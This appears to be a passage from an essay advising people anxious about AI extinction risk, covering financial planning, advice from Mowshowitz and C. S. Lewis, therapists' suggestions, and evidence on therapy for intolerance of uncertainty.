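| Looking for a job she likes | She spent less time in one she disliked | She has a better career |
| Borrowing heavily and never planning to repay | She had some expensive holidays | She is in serious debt |

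The first three choices do her little harm in one future and help her a lot in the other. Savings would also help if AI took her job, which was her original fear and is surely more likely than extinction.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter about AI, gives similar answers in *Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), even though he is very worried himself. He tells people to keep saving for retirement, to have children if they want them, and not to run up debts counting on the world to end before they have to repay them. His reasons are that the worried may be wrong, and that people who stop living normally tend to become unhappy and less useful.

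His advice fits some people less well than others. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of extinction within ten years could sensibly take a long trip now instead of waiting until she retires. But she should still be able to pay the rent if extinction doesn't happen.

In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), C. S. Lewis advised people to live with the threat of the atomic bomb as they would have lived in sixteenth-century London, when the plague came almost every year. He argued that everyone was going to die anyway, and that the bomb had only added one more way to die early. If it came, people should be "doing sensible and human things", such as working, listening to music or bathing the children.

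Mowshowitz mostly leaves aside how to spend an ordinary evening once the practical decisions are made, and Lewis gives more help with that. But the plague, to which he compares the bomb, left survivors. A mother may have accepted that she will die one day without accepting that her children might die with her. Lewis does discuss the end of everyone later in the essay, where he points out that nature will eventually destroy all life with or without a bomb, so anyone who thinks nature is all there is has to face that anyway. His own answer was that nature is not all there is, which won't console a reader who doesn't share his religion.

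How much a person should do in public depends on how much influence she has. A researcher at an AI company or a member of a legislature may be able to affect what happens, and so has good reason to spend working hours trying. The forum reader wrote that she wasn't going to solve the alignment problem with her school maths. She can vote, write to her representative and give money to a campaign she trusts, which together take a few hours a month at most.

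Someone with a master's degree in machine learning replied to her post with a suggestion that suits her better. She writes for a living, and the field badly needs people who can explain it to outsiders. This is a good idea, but for now it might give her an excuse to go back to reading every night. It would be safer to start once she can keep to her review date.

### What therapists advised in 2026

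Jenny and Justin Matthews, the two therapists CBS News interviewed in September 2026, also recommended reading less about AI and focusing on what one can control. Jenny Matthews said people should do this until there is "more concrete, undeniable information".

This may well calm people, but it is a poor rule for judging a risk. People insure their houses without undeniable evidence that they will burn. Undeniable evidence that an AI system can overpower humanity might arrive only when one has done it. Matthews was talking about how to spend one's time and probably didn't mean that the danger is zero until someone proves it, but a client could easily take her that way. A client who can't bear doubt might instead check the news every hour for the undeniable sign. A short list of events and a review date give the client the same permission to stop, without requiring certainty before she takes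 the risk seriously.

Justin Matthews said that people should research AI if they are interested in it, but not if they are acting on a fear. That would have been good advice for the forum reader on most evenings, but fear is sometimes a good reason to look for an answer, as when someone finds a lump and shows it to a doctor. The reader can judge whether to act on a fear by asking whether any answer she might find would change what she does next.

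Other advice was more about work and meaning than about extinction. The Week cites a suggestion from *Psychology Today* that therapists help clients distinguish their goals from their values, since machines may put some professional goals out of reach. For example, a content writer may never run a department if AI does most of the writing, but if she values explaining things clearly, she can still do that for her friends or her town. The distinction helps with the fear of losing a job but not with the fear of extinction, since extinction would end both the goals and the values.

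### Honesty and action

These habits can make her feel better without deceiving her about the danger, which hasn't changed. She would be deceiving herself if she lowered her estimate because a lower one was more comfortable, but she has written down her range and said in advance what would change it. Similarly, the patients who postponed their worries didn't have to believe that the worries were false. They practised noticing a worry and letting it go, and learned that they had some control over what they did next.

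Whestler, who asked on an online forum whether therapy had helped anyone with thoughts of AI doom, had noticed something similar. Deliberately not thinking about AI for periods of time had improved Whestler's mood but hadn't changed Whestler's beliefs. This is one person's experience, and a longer break could have a different effect. A person who never looks at the subject may slowly forget why she was concerned, and the review date guards against that.

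The opposite objection, that calm people do nothing, has more evidence. Nieman Lab reproduces the summary of a study by the psychologist Brett Ford and her colleagues, in which Americans kept diaries about politics, 198 for two weeks and 811 for three. Daily political events upset people and were associated with worse psychological and physical wellbeing, but also made them more motivated to volunteer or protest. People who calmed themselves, for instance by distracting themselves, felt better but were less motivated to act.

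So calm may have a drawback: if everyone who fears AI calmed down at once, politicians would probably hear from fewer of them. But people who feel motivated don't always act. In the climate experiment in 63 countries, the gloomy message made people keener to share information but led them to plant fewer trees. The forum reader described herself as paralysed, so she wasn't doing much out of fear that she would stop doing if she calmed down. If she decides to write to her representative on the first Saturday of the month, she can do it whatever her mood.

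### When to get help

Concern about AI doesn't need treatment, and a few bad nights after a frightening podcast usually don't either. A person should see a doctor or therapist if worry has kept her from sleeping, working or looking after her family for more than a couple of weeks, or if she keeps trying to stop checking and can't. The forum reader, who spent all her free time searching and had given up on her plans, had good reason to seek help. Anyone who is thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or emergency services at once.

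Jenny Matthews recommends that people with tightness in the chest or trouble breathing name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. The exercise is harmless and may help, though CBS News cites no evidence for it. New or severe chest pain needs medical attention first.

Some therapists directly treat the inability to bear uncertainty. In *Behavioral Experiments for Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2022), 30 adults with generalized anxiety disorder had 12 weekly sessions in which they learned to test their worst beliefs about uncertainty, while another 30 waited. One example of such a belief, from Veeva's registry entry for a similar trial, *A single component CBT for GAD*, is "uncertainty makes me unable to act". The treated patients improved more on every measure, and patients kept their gains over the following year. In *Behavioural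 experiments for intolerance of uncertainty* (2026), Wilson, Abbott and colleagues shortened the treatment to two one-hour video sessions. In their trial of 40 adults, worry was the only measure that improved more with treatment than with waiting.

It is less clear whether therapy focused on uncertainty works better than other therapy. *The impact of psychological treatment on intolerance of uncertainty* (2023) combined 26 studies of people with generalized anxiety. The focused therapy had better results than general cognitive behavioural therapy when treatment ended, but not at later follow-ups. Näsling, Åström and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Psychotherapy on Intolerance of Uncertainty*, found a large average benefit over no treatment, but no significant benefit over other active treatments. A person who can't find a specialist therefore probably loses little by seeing a good general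 therapist.

The approach does have an advantage when a fear may be partly warranted, because the therapist doesn't have to know how dangerous AI is. If he told the forum reader that she had nothing to fear, he would be claiming to know more than the experts do, and she has read enough to notice. He would also be claiming too much if he agreed that everyone was doomed. Therapists already face this problem with people who have had cancer and fear that it will return, as it sometimes does.

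He can ask her instead what she thinks would happen if she stopped checking. She might predict that after a week without forecasts she would be too anxious to work and would have missed something she needed to know. She writes this down, stops checking for a week and compares the prediction with what happened. She knows no more about 2036 afterward, but she has tested a belief that kept her at her screen every evening.

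Finding a suitable therapist can take more than one attempt. Whestler chose one partly because the preferred therapists had no free appointments, and got "blank looks" in two sessions. It may help to ask beforehand whether the therapist has worked with realistic fears, such as those of people with a serious illness, and to explain that the aim is to sleep and work normally, whatever is true about AI. Video sessions widen the choice of therapists. In *A Multisite Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trial of the Efficacy of Cognitive-Behavior Therapy*, 148 adults had 15 weekly sessions of a therapy based on intolerance of uncertainty, and it worked about as well by video as in person.

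One commenter advised Whestler to get a prescription for antidepressants, saying it doesn't hurt to try them. Doctors prescribe some antidepressants for anxiety, but the drugs can have side effects and don't suit everyone, so whether to try them is a decision to make with a doctor.
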